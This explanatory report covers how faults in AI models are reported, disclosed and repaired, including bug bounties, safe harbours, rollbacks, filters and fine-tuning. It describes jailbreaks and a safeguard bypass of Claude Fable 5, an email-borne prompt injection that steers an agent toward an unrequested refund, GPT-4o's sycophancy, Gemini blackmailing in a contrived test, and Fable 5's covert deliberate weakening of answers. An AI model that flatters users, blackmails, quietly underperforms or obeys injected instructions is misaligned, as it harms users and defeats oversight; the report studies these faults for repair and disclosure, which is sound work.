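OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It mainly covers agents, and accepts reports of an agent taking a harmful action if the harm is plausible and material. It also accepts attacks in which text planted by an outsider hijacks a user's agent, but only if they work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many times a researcher must try the attack. An attack that works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts, so a short test would let through many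 attacks below the threshold.

Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The pharmacist's report could meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because an outsider can rarely name a discrete step that would correct something a model has learned, so the salt error almost certainly wouldn't earn a reward.

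The rewards also favour software flaws. The Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500 (Quinn, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*). In November 2026, OpenAI raised its maximum reward for a security flaw in its software to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The main exception is a private programme for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a range of requests. In July, OpenAI doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

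The terms of Anthropic's public bounty, updated in May 2026, similarly exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and direct people who find them to an email address. Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks in separate programmes. One offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In another, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with a protected model, and four teams shared $55,000, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies. The result shows that a well-defined challenge can attract a lot of testing, but not how a company treats an unexpected fault reported by email.

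Response times are also better defined for security flaws than for problems with model behaviour. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days and to make "best efforts" to finish its investigation promptly. It sets no deadline for a fix and no separate response time for emails about model behaviour. Among the policies Piao and colleagues studied, 65% of those that mention AI include a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others.

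There is little evidence of what happens after a report is submitted. Piao and colleagues cite one research team that reported the same weakness to several providers of commercial language models, received little response, and found that most had not fixed it at the time. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, complains that outsiders can't see which safety reports OpenAI accepts or why. Its author suspects OpenAI may be keeping payouts down, but thinks it more likely that the systems are already mostly robust. OpenAI says its safety and security teams review submissions and may pass them between the two programmes. That doesn't answer the complaint, which OpenAI could settle by publishing how many reports it receives, accepts and fixes.

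### Legal protection for testers

A researcher who asks a model thousands of questions may be breaking the company's terms of service. Many terms prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets argue that broad readings of these phrases deter people from looking for flaws. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

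US law only partly protects researchers who look for flaws in AI models. In 2022, the Department of Justice said it would no longer bring criminal charges under the country's main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, a researcher studying why a chatbot gives bad medical advice may not be doing security research in the usual sense.

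Companies can offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. HackerOne (2026) launched a standard version for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it also agree to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment.

Anthropic's bounty terms have their own safe harbour, but it applies only if the researcher has acted in good faith "in our sole determination". In a dispute, a researcher whose findings embarrass the company has to trust its judgement of their motives. Longpre and Appel want companies to refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules of engagement. Anthropic's safe harbour covers research into "vulnerabilities", but the policy puts model behaviour out of scope, so it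 is unclear whether someone who emails Anthropic about a jailbreak has the same protection.

### Flaws that several models share

Models from different companies often have the same weaknesses, partly because developers train them in similar ways. If the home cook finds the salt error in a rival model too, both developers need the report, as do the makers of apps built on either model. At present, the person who found the flaw usually has to send all of these reports. Until it replaced its disclosure policy in May, Anthropic asked researchers to report separately to each affected company (Anthropic 2026). It still allows them to do this under its current terms. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

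The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the data suppliers, developers, hosts and app makers concerned, and eventually to the public. FLARE-AI already suggests recipients based on the model named in the report, but it can't yet trace a flaw through the supply chain, for instance from an open-weight model to its fine-tuned derivatives. Longpre and colleagues leave that for future work, although the people running those derivatives may be the hardest to reach.

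Flaws also carry over from one model to its successors. Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty platform for AI flaws, tested jailbreaks it already knew about on three Anthropic models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The decline suggests that Anthropic's safeguards improved, but those 11 worked on the day Fable 5 came out.

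Fable 5 also shows how badly triage can go without an agreed measure of severity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

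Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the attack code, including models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. This suggests the bypass was real but gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. A comparison with other models at the start might have led to a narrower response.

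Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall, regardless of the other three factors. Such a scale would help companies and governments discuss future cases like Fable 5. It can't rank the pharmacy assistant's advice, because that advice could injure a customer without helping any attacker.

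### Publishing before there is a fix

The main objection to disclosure is that it tells abusers about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Longpre and Appel accept that this is a serious concern for jailbreaks that make a model give dangerous help. Their coordination centre would set a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. A central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI keeps no copies of the reports people write with it by default.

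In its proposal for the severity scale, Anthropic endorses the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. That view is based on experience with software, where defenders can usually install a patch. It is less convincing for a jailbreak that no one knows how to stop, and the case for withholding the method is stronger then.

But secrecy without a time limit also has drawbacks. In its bounty terms, Anthropic asks researchers to publish nothing about a vulnerability until they have written confirmation from the company, and it sets no deadline for its reply. If developers applied the same rule to the paracetamol fault, other pharmacies could go on using the model without knowing that they should send dosage questions to a pharmacist.

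A researcher can often avoid this by publishing the effect and withholding the method. For example, a pharmacy can act on the warning "This model sometimes gives unsafe advice about combining medicines", which contains nothing an abuser could use. Most behaviour faults, including the salt error, involve no method worth hiding, so the reporter can publish as soon as the developer has had a fair chance to check the facts. If the method is dangerous, the reporter can send it privately to the affected developers, agree on a deadline with them, and then publish how often the flaw occurs and which companies have dealt with it.

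## Fixes made by the original developer

A developer that has confirmed a flaw can restrict access to the model, change the system prompt, add a filter, return users to an earlier version, retrain the model or replace it. Restricting access may take only hours, but replacing the model can take months, so developers often use a fast measure to limit the harm while they work on a slower one.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early account of this toolkit. They focused mainly on catastrophic risks, such as a released model that turns out to help people design biological weapons, and borrowed from how security teams respond to cyberattacks. They list five kinds of correction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing or filtering some of its abilities, prohibiting some uses, and shutting it down. All five restrict what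 people can do with a model without changing what it has learned. They also describe four stages of response (preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up), with repair coming only in the last.

They illustrate the process with an invented case. A company raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts, and customers start building agents that work for long stretches without help. Journalists then discover that some of these agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team already has a plan for this kind of misuse. The team restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and tells customers and government agencies what it has done. Several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other restrictions, it lifts the limit.

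The exception for emergency services exists because businesses come to depend on a model, and cutting them off can itself cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model after release, and to agree with customers on fallback systems in advance.

### The tools, from fastest to slowest

The times in this table are rough and come mostly from the cases described below.

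| Tool | What it changes | Time needed | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Who can use the model, how often and for what | Hours | The fault, for anyone who still has access |
| Change the system prompt | Behaviour in products that use that prompt | Hours | The weights, and products with other prompts |
| Add a filter | Which requests and answers get through | Hours for an existing filter, weeks for a new one | The model's tendency to misbehave |
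| Roll back | The version users get | About a day | Faults the earlier version already had |
| Retrain | The weights | Weeks to months | Older versions still in use |
| Replace the model | The weights, and often much else | Months | The old model, while it stays on sale |

Restricting access works even when nobody knows the cause of a fault, but it takes away the model's good uses. For example, Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 took effect the same day but cut off every user.

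A developer can correct a fault in its own products by changing the system prompt, long before the next round of training. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some ways at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, explains that changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed this, and that the company is working on a training fix for future models. But a business that built a counselling service on Fable 5 would have had to write its own correction. Prompt changes can also do damage. In April 2026, Anthropic found that an instruction to keep answers short had lowered the quality of Claude's code.

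Anthropic's cybersecurity filters also inconvenience users, because the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin means that someone who gets slightly past a filter reaches only those requests, not the dangerous ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model. In the company's apps, a blocked request goes to an older Opus model and the user gets a notice. In the API, the request fails and returns a reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback.

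Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Developers can retrain a filter to make fewer mistakes, but this takes time. When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it again temporarily chose a wider margin while it worked to reduce false alarms.

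Retraining changes the model's own tendencies, but it can make some of them worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in long test conversations, the model handled the subject of biological weapons better than its predecessor, Opus 5, but did worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. A customer who switches to the new model to fix one fault may therefore get another.

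### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how, in April 2025, the company changed a system prompt and then rolled back a whole model within about two days.

On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for people's mental health.

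Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

OpenAI's explanation centres on the reward signals it used in reinforcement learning. These signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

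A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose training combines two signals in a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂

Here *r*₁ is the primary signal, *r*₂ is user approval, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.1, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.77 to 0.54. If approval has a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.70 to 0.65. The ranking flips when the weight of approval passes 3/7, or about 43%. A useful signal can therefore do harm when its weight is too high.

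The update also included changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem when combined with the others. The company had seen memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Its safety tests focused on direct harms by malicious users, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had only these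 impressions as grounds for holding back the update, and released it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. If people tend to reward flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both the training and the trial.

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics are good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also admitted that it had expected the update's effects to be subtle and so had not announced it, and promised to announce even small changes and describe their known limitations.

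Rolling back let OpenAI repair the model before it knew exactly what had gone wrong. This worked only because the previous version was better, so it would not have helped with a fault that every version shared. The rollback also removed whatever the update had improved. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or about one every ten weeks, which suggests how long users might wait for a retrained version.

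### Correcting the training answers

Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the obvious repair for a fault caused by bad training examples, deleting them and training again, can fail badly. They describe their experiments in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) means fine-tuning a model on example answers, which another model, the teacher, often writes. Google DeepMind's earlier post *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* found that most of the safety-relevant traits studied in Gemini came from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from reinforcement learning.

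Engels and Nanda studied three unwanted traits in Gemini 3 Flash:

- Date confusion: the model doubted that it was really 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
- Blackmail: in a highly contrived test, it used compromising information to get its way.
- Negative emotion: it expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong.

To find out where these traits came from, they trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 training prompts from Olmo 3, an open model that didn't show the traits. They did this once with Olmo's original training answers and once with new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with the Gemini answers but not with the Olmo ones. Since the prompts were the same, the answers must have caused the difference.

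The researchers next looked for smaller groups of answers that affected each trait. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, even though the model was still trained on Gemini's answers to the other prompts. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

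One possible reason is that Gemini's other answers contained milder versions of the behaviour, or were typical of an assistant that would behave this way. If so, the model could still pick up the trait from the remaining answers after the researchers deleted the worst examples, whereas a replacement answer shows it what to do instead. Engels and Nanda could not tell which explanation was right. Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. Adding Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, from a set of safety examples in which one of the models refused, was enough to increase it.

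The third trait, negative emotion, responded differently. It fell when the researchers changed the prompts, but the choice of teacher made little difference. The results are preliminary, and the researchers trained a new version from the pretrained model rather than patching the Gemini that customers were using. A developer using this method would have to repeat part of the model's training.

Only Google can do that for Gemini, because it requires the pretrained model. Outsiders can still study the effect on other models, and *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes a simple way to do so without a developer's training system.

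*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting bad training data with correcting it, using a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Epifano fine-tuned the model on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of harmless conversations. This produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. Epifano then repeated the training after either deleting some of the bad answers or having another model correct them. The table shows how often an AI judge rated the resulting models' answers to 56 open-ended questions as misaligned. With the original data, the rate was 28.5%.

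| Share of bad answers changed | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the difference at 10% could be due to chance. At 25% and 50%, correction was clearly better than deletion. It also improved the model's medical advice much more.

Epifano also tried to repair the model after it had learned the bad advice. A short round of further training on corrected answers cut the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, while training on ordinary conversations cut it to 14.9%. Training on correct answers to different medical questions worked about as well as training on the corrected answers, cutting the rate to 2.5%.

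This last result means that someone with the weights and a good set of medical answers could have fixed the model without seeing the examples that damaged it. But Epifano created the fault deliberately with a very small adapter, and did not test whether the repair would survive more training. A fault from a developer's full post-training may be harder to remove.

### When the fix is in a newer model

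Developers don't always repair a model after releasing it. Sometimes they release a new model that behaves better and keep selling the old one without fixing it.

In August 2026, the French technology site Begeek reported in *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's rules prohibit, in response to all ten direct requests in a test. Ten requests are a small sample, but if they were independent, a model that complied less than 74% of the time would have had under a 5% chance of complying with all ten. An independent researcher in the UK had also found a way to overcome older Claude models' refusals over several messages, but newer models, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, resisted it.

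Opus 4.6 was still popular. On one day in August, it handled about 1.17 million requests through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The researcher was particularly worried about children and teenagers. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but 3% of 13- to 17-year-olds in a 2025 Pew survey said they had used Claude.

According to Begeek, Anthropic says that prohibited content ranges from benign to harmful, and that it sometimes responds to milder cases only with closer monitoring. The company also says that sexual and romantic uses make up less than 0.1% of conversations, and that a weakness in this area doesn't imply one in more dangerous areas such as cyberattacks or biology. The last point is reasonable because Anthropic protects those areas with separate filters. The 0.1% figure is less reassuring, because it measures how often people seek such content rather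 than how easily a teenager could get it.

The researcher had reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty programme and by email, and reportedly received only automated replies. Three months later, Opus 4.6 was still available. Anthropic's earliest possible retirement date for the model is 5 February 2027, according to *Claude Opus 4.6* (Dubach, 2026, updated 7 November). Customers will therefore be able to use it for nearly ten months after the release of the more resistant Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026.

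Developers have good reasons to keep selling old models. Businesses have built and tested products around them, and a forced switch could break those products. Some people also prefer an older model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available, partly because many users and researchers found it especially compelling. A developer can still protect an old model that it keeps available. Anthropic could put a new filter in front of Opus 4.6 without changing its weights, though the filter would block some harmless requests.

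### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

A developer that controls a model can also change it in ways that users don't want or can't see. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would give deliberately weaker help with some work on building advanced AI, including the design of systems for training large models.

Unlike Fable 5's other new restrictions, such as those on cybersecurity and biology, this one was not visible to users. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a passage in which Anthropic wrote that users would not see the safeguards and that Fable 5 would not switch to another model. It would continue to answer, but less effectively. The original text, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and using a small fine-tuned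 add-on. Developers can also use all three to repair a model. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic worried that Claude could help other companies build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the limits would enforce that rule against people willing to break it. A hidden limit is also harder to work around than an open refusal because people don't know when they have triggered it.

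*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the immediate outcry the secrecy caused. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research and so increase its lead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds that critics feared the restrictions would hold back academic research.

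The limits would also have made faults harder to diagnose. A researcher who got a poor answer about training a model could not have told whether Fable 5 was bad at the task or the limits had made its answer worse, even by comparing it with another model.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. It apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. According to the revised system card of 11 June, Fable 5 now passes such requests to an Opus model, as it does with requests covered by its other restrictions, and users of Anthropic's apps see a notice. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, although Willison (2026) argued that dropping it would have been much better.

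The public could object so quickly because Anthropic had described the limits in its system card. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed them, people might not have noticed for a long time, since few requests were affected and the answers would still have looked helpful.

### Should repair be left to the developer?

Developers are best equipped to repair closed models because they have the weights, the training examples, the earlier versions and the staff who built them. They can also deliver a fix quickly, as when OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o reached everyone using ChatGPT in about a day. Separate repairs by thousands of businesses would have taken much longer and left many people with the faulty version. A developer can also test a change against many uses before releasing it, whereas a pharmacy chain fixing its own assistant has no reason to check whether the change makes the model worse at writing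 code.

Another reason for the original developer to handle dangerous faults is that a developer that controls access can block an abuser, restrict a feature or shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of the most advanced models keep this control, but acknowledge that developers' restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model's weights are public. Giving outsiders the power to retrain a model's safeguards would also let some of them remove those safeguards.

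The main argument against relying on the developer is that it may not want to fix the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that restricting a model can cost a company money, damage its reputation and expose it to legal claims. A company that withdraws a faulty model may lose customers to competitors that keep selling theirs. Its staff is also limited, so a fault that affects a few pharmacies may wait behind one that affects millions of people.

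Developers can also be wrong about what counts as a fault. OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to its own testers' doubts, and Anthropic treated a hidden reduction in quality as a safeguard until its customers complained. Such a mistake affects all of a model's users at once. Customers of a closed model can complain or leave, but they often can't undo the change.

Even if these objections are right, outsiders still can't retrain a closed model. But the objections do support requiring developers to announce changes, explain why they leave a reported fault in place, and let customers test a new version before the old one disappears.

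## Fixes a deploying company can make to a closed model

A company that deploys a closed model can change the prompt, its own filters, and the tools the model uses, and can choose which version and supplier to use. It can't retrain the original model, but some suppliers let it fine-tune a private copy. The company can easily correct a misleading instruction, but a gap in what the model learned is much harder to fix from outside.

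### Rewriting the prompt

Changing the system prompt is quick and works best on faults of tone, scope or missing context. Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant approves taking flu powder with paracetamol tablets because it compares brand names instead of ingredients. The chain could instruct it to list the active ingredients of both products first and refer the customer to a pharmacist if any appears twice. This has a good chance of working because the model can already compare two lists. But if the leaflets supplied to the model leave out an ingredient, better instructions won't reliably help.

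Google Cloud tells its customers that system instructions can be highly effective, but that a model may not follow them and determined attackers may get around them. The chain therefore has to test the new prompt. If it asks 200 questions about combining medicines and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 such questions a month would produce 150 dangerous answers. The test should also include questions the assistant already handled well, because a new instruction can make other answers worse, as happened when Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short made Claude's code worse.

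A deployer should keep its prompts and test questions in its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts and its Evals testing platform to close on 30 November 2026.

### Narrowing permissions and requiring approval

If a model takes harmful actions, the deployer can remove the tool it uses or restrict what the tool may do. For example, an assistant that only looks up orders doesn't need permission to change them.

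Some controls check individual actions. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a policy engine that evaluates an agent's tool calls. By default, it also takes account of what the user wanted. This helps against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. For example, if a customer asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to issue a refund, the refund doesn't match the request. Since October 2026 the engine has also supported agents that run on other companies' models, including Claude, so a deployer can keep its policies when it changes supplier. It doesn't support streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece.

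The deployer can require a person to approve riskier actions. Google's tool for letting a model operate a computer has settings that do this for actions such as financial transactions and changes to data, and administrators can impose them across a whole organisation. Approval suits rare, serious actions. If an agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day and only one is wrong, the reviewer may start approving them by habit.

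Neither measure fixes bad advice, because the pharmacy's assistant doesn't need tools to wrongly tell a customer that two medicines are safe together. The chain could have a pharmacist approve every answer about doses, but customers would then have to wait.

### What a filter stops and what it blocks by mistake

Google sells configurable filters for Gemini because the model's default safety might not meet an organisation's needs, as Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* acknowledges. Such filters work best on content recognisable from the text alone, such as threats or sexual material. A harmful-content filter would probably pass the paracetamol answer because it is polite and looks like normal health advice. An ordinary program that looks up both products' ingredients in a database would be a better check.

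A deployer's filter, like a developer's, can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a deployer's 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of them blocks 950. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it turns away 9,990.

The share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

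where *p* is the share of all requests that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Here it comes to 8.7%, so more than nine in ten blocked users have done nothing wrong. For half the blocked requests to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

The deployer can also reduce false alarms by running the filter only where harm is most likely. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests are among 50,000 questions about medicines. If the filter checks only those questions, it stops 760 harmful requests and blocks 492 harmless ones. It misses 240 harmful requests instead of 50 but blocks about 95% fewer harmless ones.

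The company could also block a request only when two filters both flag it. If both had the rates above and made their mistakes independently, they would stop about 900 harmful requests and block about 100 harmless ones. Filters trained on similar data are likely to share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

These calculations require rates measured on the deployer's own traffic, because a supplier's figure may apply only to the attacks the supplier tested. Google Cloud recommends building separate sets of harmful and harmless requests to measure what a configuration catches and what it wrongly blocks.

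The set of harmless test requests has to be large to measure a filter's false-alarm rate precisely. If a filter blocks 5 of 500 harmless test requests, its true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.4% to 2.3%. Across a million harmless requests, it could wrongly block roughly 4,000 to 23,000.

### Keeping an old version or changing supplier

If a fault appeared with a new version, the deployer may be able to return to the previous one. Suppliers give versions dated names, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", and a deployer can "pin" a version by specifying its dated name in their software, which will then keep using it until the supplier retires it. Pinning protects the deployer from faults in later versions, but it also preserves the old version's faults and delays improvements. The supplier can also still change the filters around the model.

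Pinning a model version also works only until the developer retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, though preview models may get only about two weeks. On 14 October 2026, however, it gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, and its schedule doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice. With OpenAI's agreement, a deployer may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

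A model can also disappear without notice, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. Pinning the version would have made no difference.

Changing supplier can remove a fault specific to one model. Gray Swan's tests of cheating found large differences between models. But changing supplier won't correct a faulty leaflet, and the new model may share the old one's weakness. It will also respond differently to the deployer's prompts. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the results before moving real traffic.

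A company that uses several models can send a request to another model when the first one fails. Many companies already use several. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* cites a 2025 survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs, in which 37% said they used five or more. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to share data under the owner's control, also warns that users may avoid safeguards by choosing the least restricted model, and that it can be hard to tell which model caused a mistake when several contribute to an answer.

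### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

Fine-tuning can help when the desired behaviour is easier to show in examples than to describe in a prompt. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples, suggests starting with 50 good ones, and recommends hundreds or thousands. To correct the advice about paracetamol, the pharmacy chain would need to write or collect many conversations about different combinations of medicines, including safe ones. Without the safe ones, the model might learn to warn against every combination.

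The fine-tuning services mostly offer older or smaller models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Google added Gemini 3.8 Flash in November 2026, but its release notes up to 23 November announce no fine-tuning for the newer Gemini 4 models. The table leaves out the open-weight models that Microsoft and AWS also let customers tune.

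| Supplier | Closed language models that customers can tune | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | Active existing customers only; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Generally available |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and GPT-5 | As listed in May 2026; GPT-5 in private preview |
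| AWS | Amazon's Nova models and Claude 3 Haiku | As listed in July 2026 |

A tuned copy lasts only as long as the model it came from. A company that tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI on 5 January 2027 will lose the tuned model nine days later, when OpenAI shuts down the original. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer running a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro described having to plan for its June 2026 shutdown when no Gemini 3 model was yet open to tuning. After a shutdown, a customer still has the training examples but must tune and test another model.

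Some suppliers also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a grader, a program or model that scores answers during training. The pharmacy's grader could give zero to any answer that approves two products with the same active ingredient. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as the only supported model, and OpenAI scheduled o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Amazon Bedrock supports the method for Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

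Suppliers screen customers' fine-tuning because it can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. In 2025, Microsoft described two checks. The first scans the training examples for harmful content, such as hate, violence or self-harm. If it finds content above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. The second tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can use it. The first check could hinder a safety repair, because teaching a model to refuse harmful requests normally requires including such requests in the training examples.

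OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit acts, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. It blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. The categories mainly concern prohibited content, so a model that learned to give confident but wrong advice about painkillers might pass. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own tests.

Customers learn which categories failed, but OpenAI's guide doesn't give the pass thresholds. Customers also never receive the model's weights or original post-training data, so they can't directly check what their examples may have overwritten.

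Some customers get even less explanation. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe although OpenAI's own moderation model flagged nothing in it. The same file had worked with GPT-3.5. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed tests that the earlier one had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. These two complaints don't show how often such errors happen, but neither customer could have found the cause alone.

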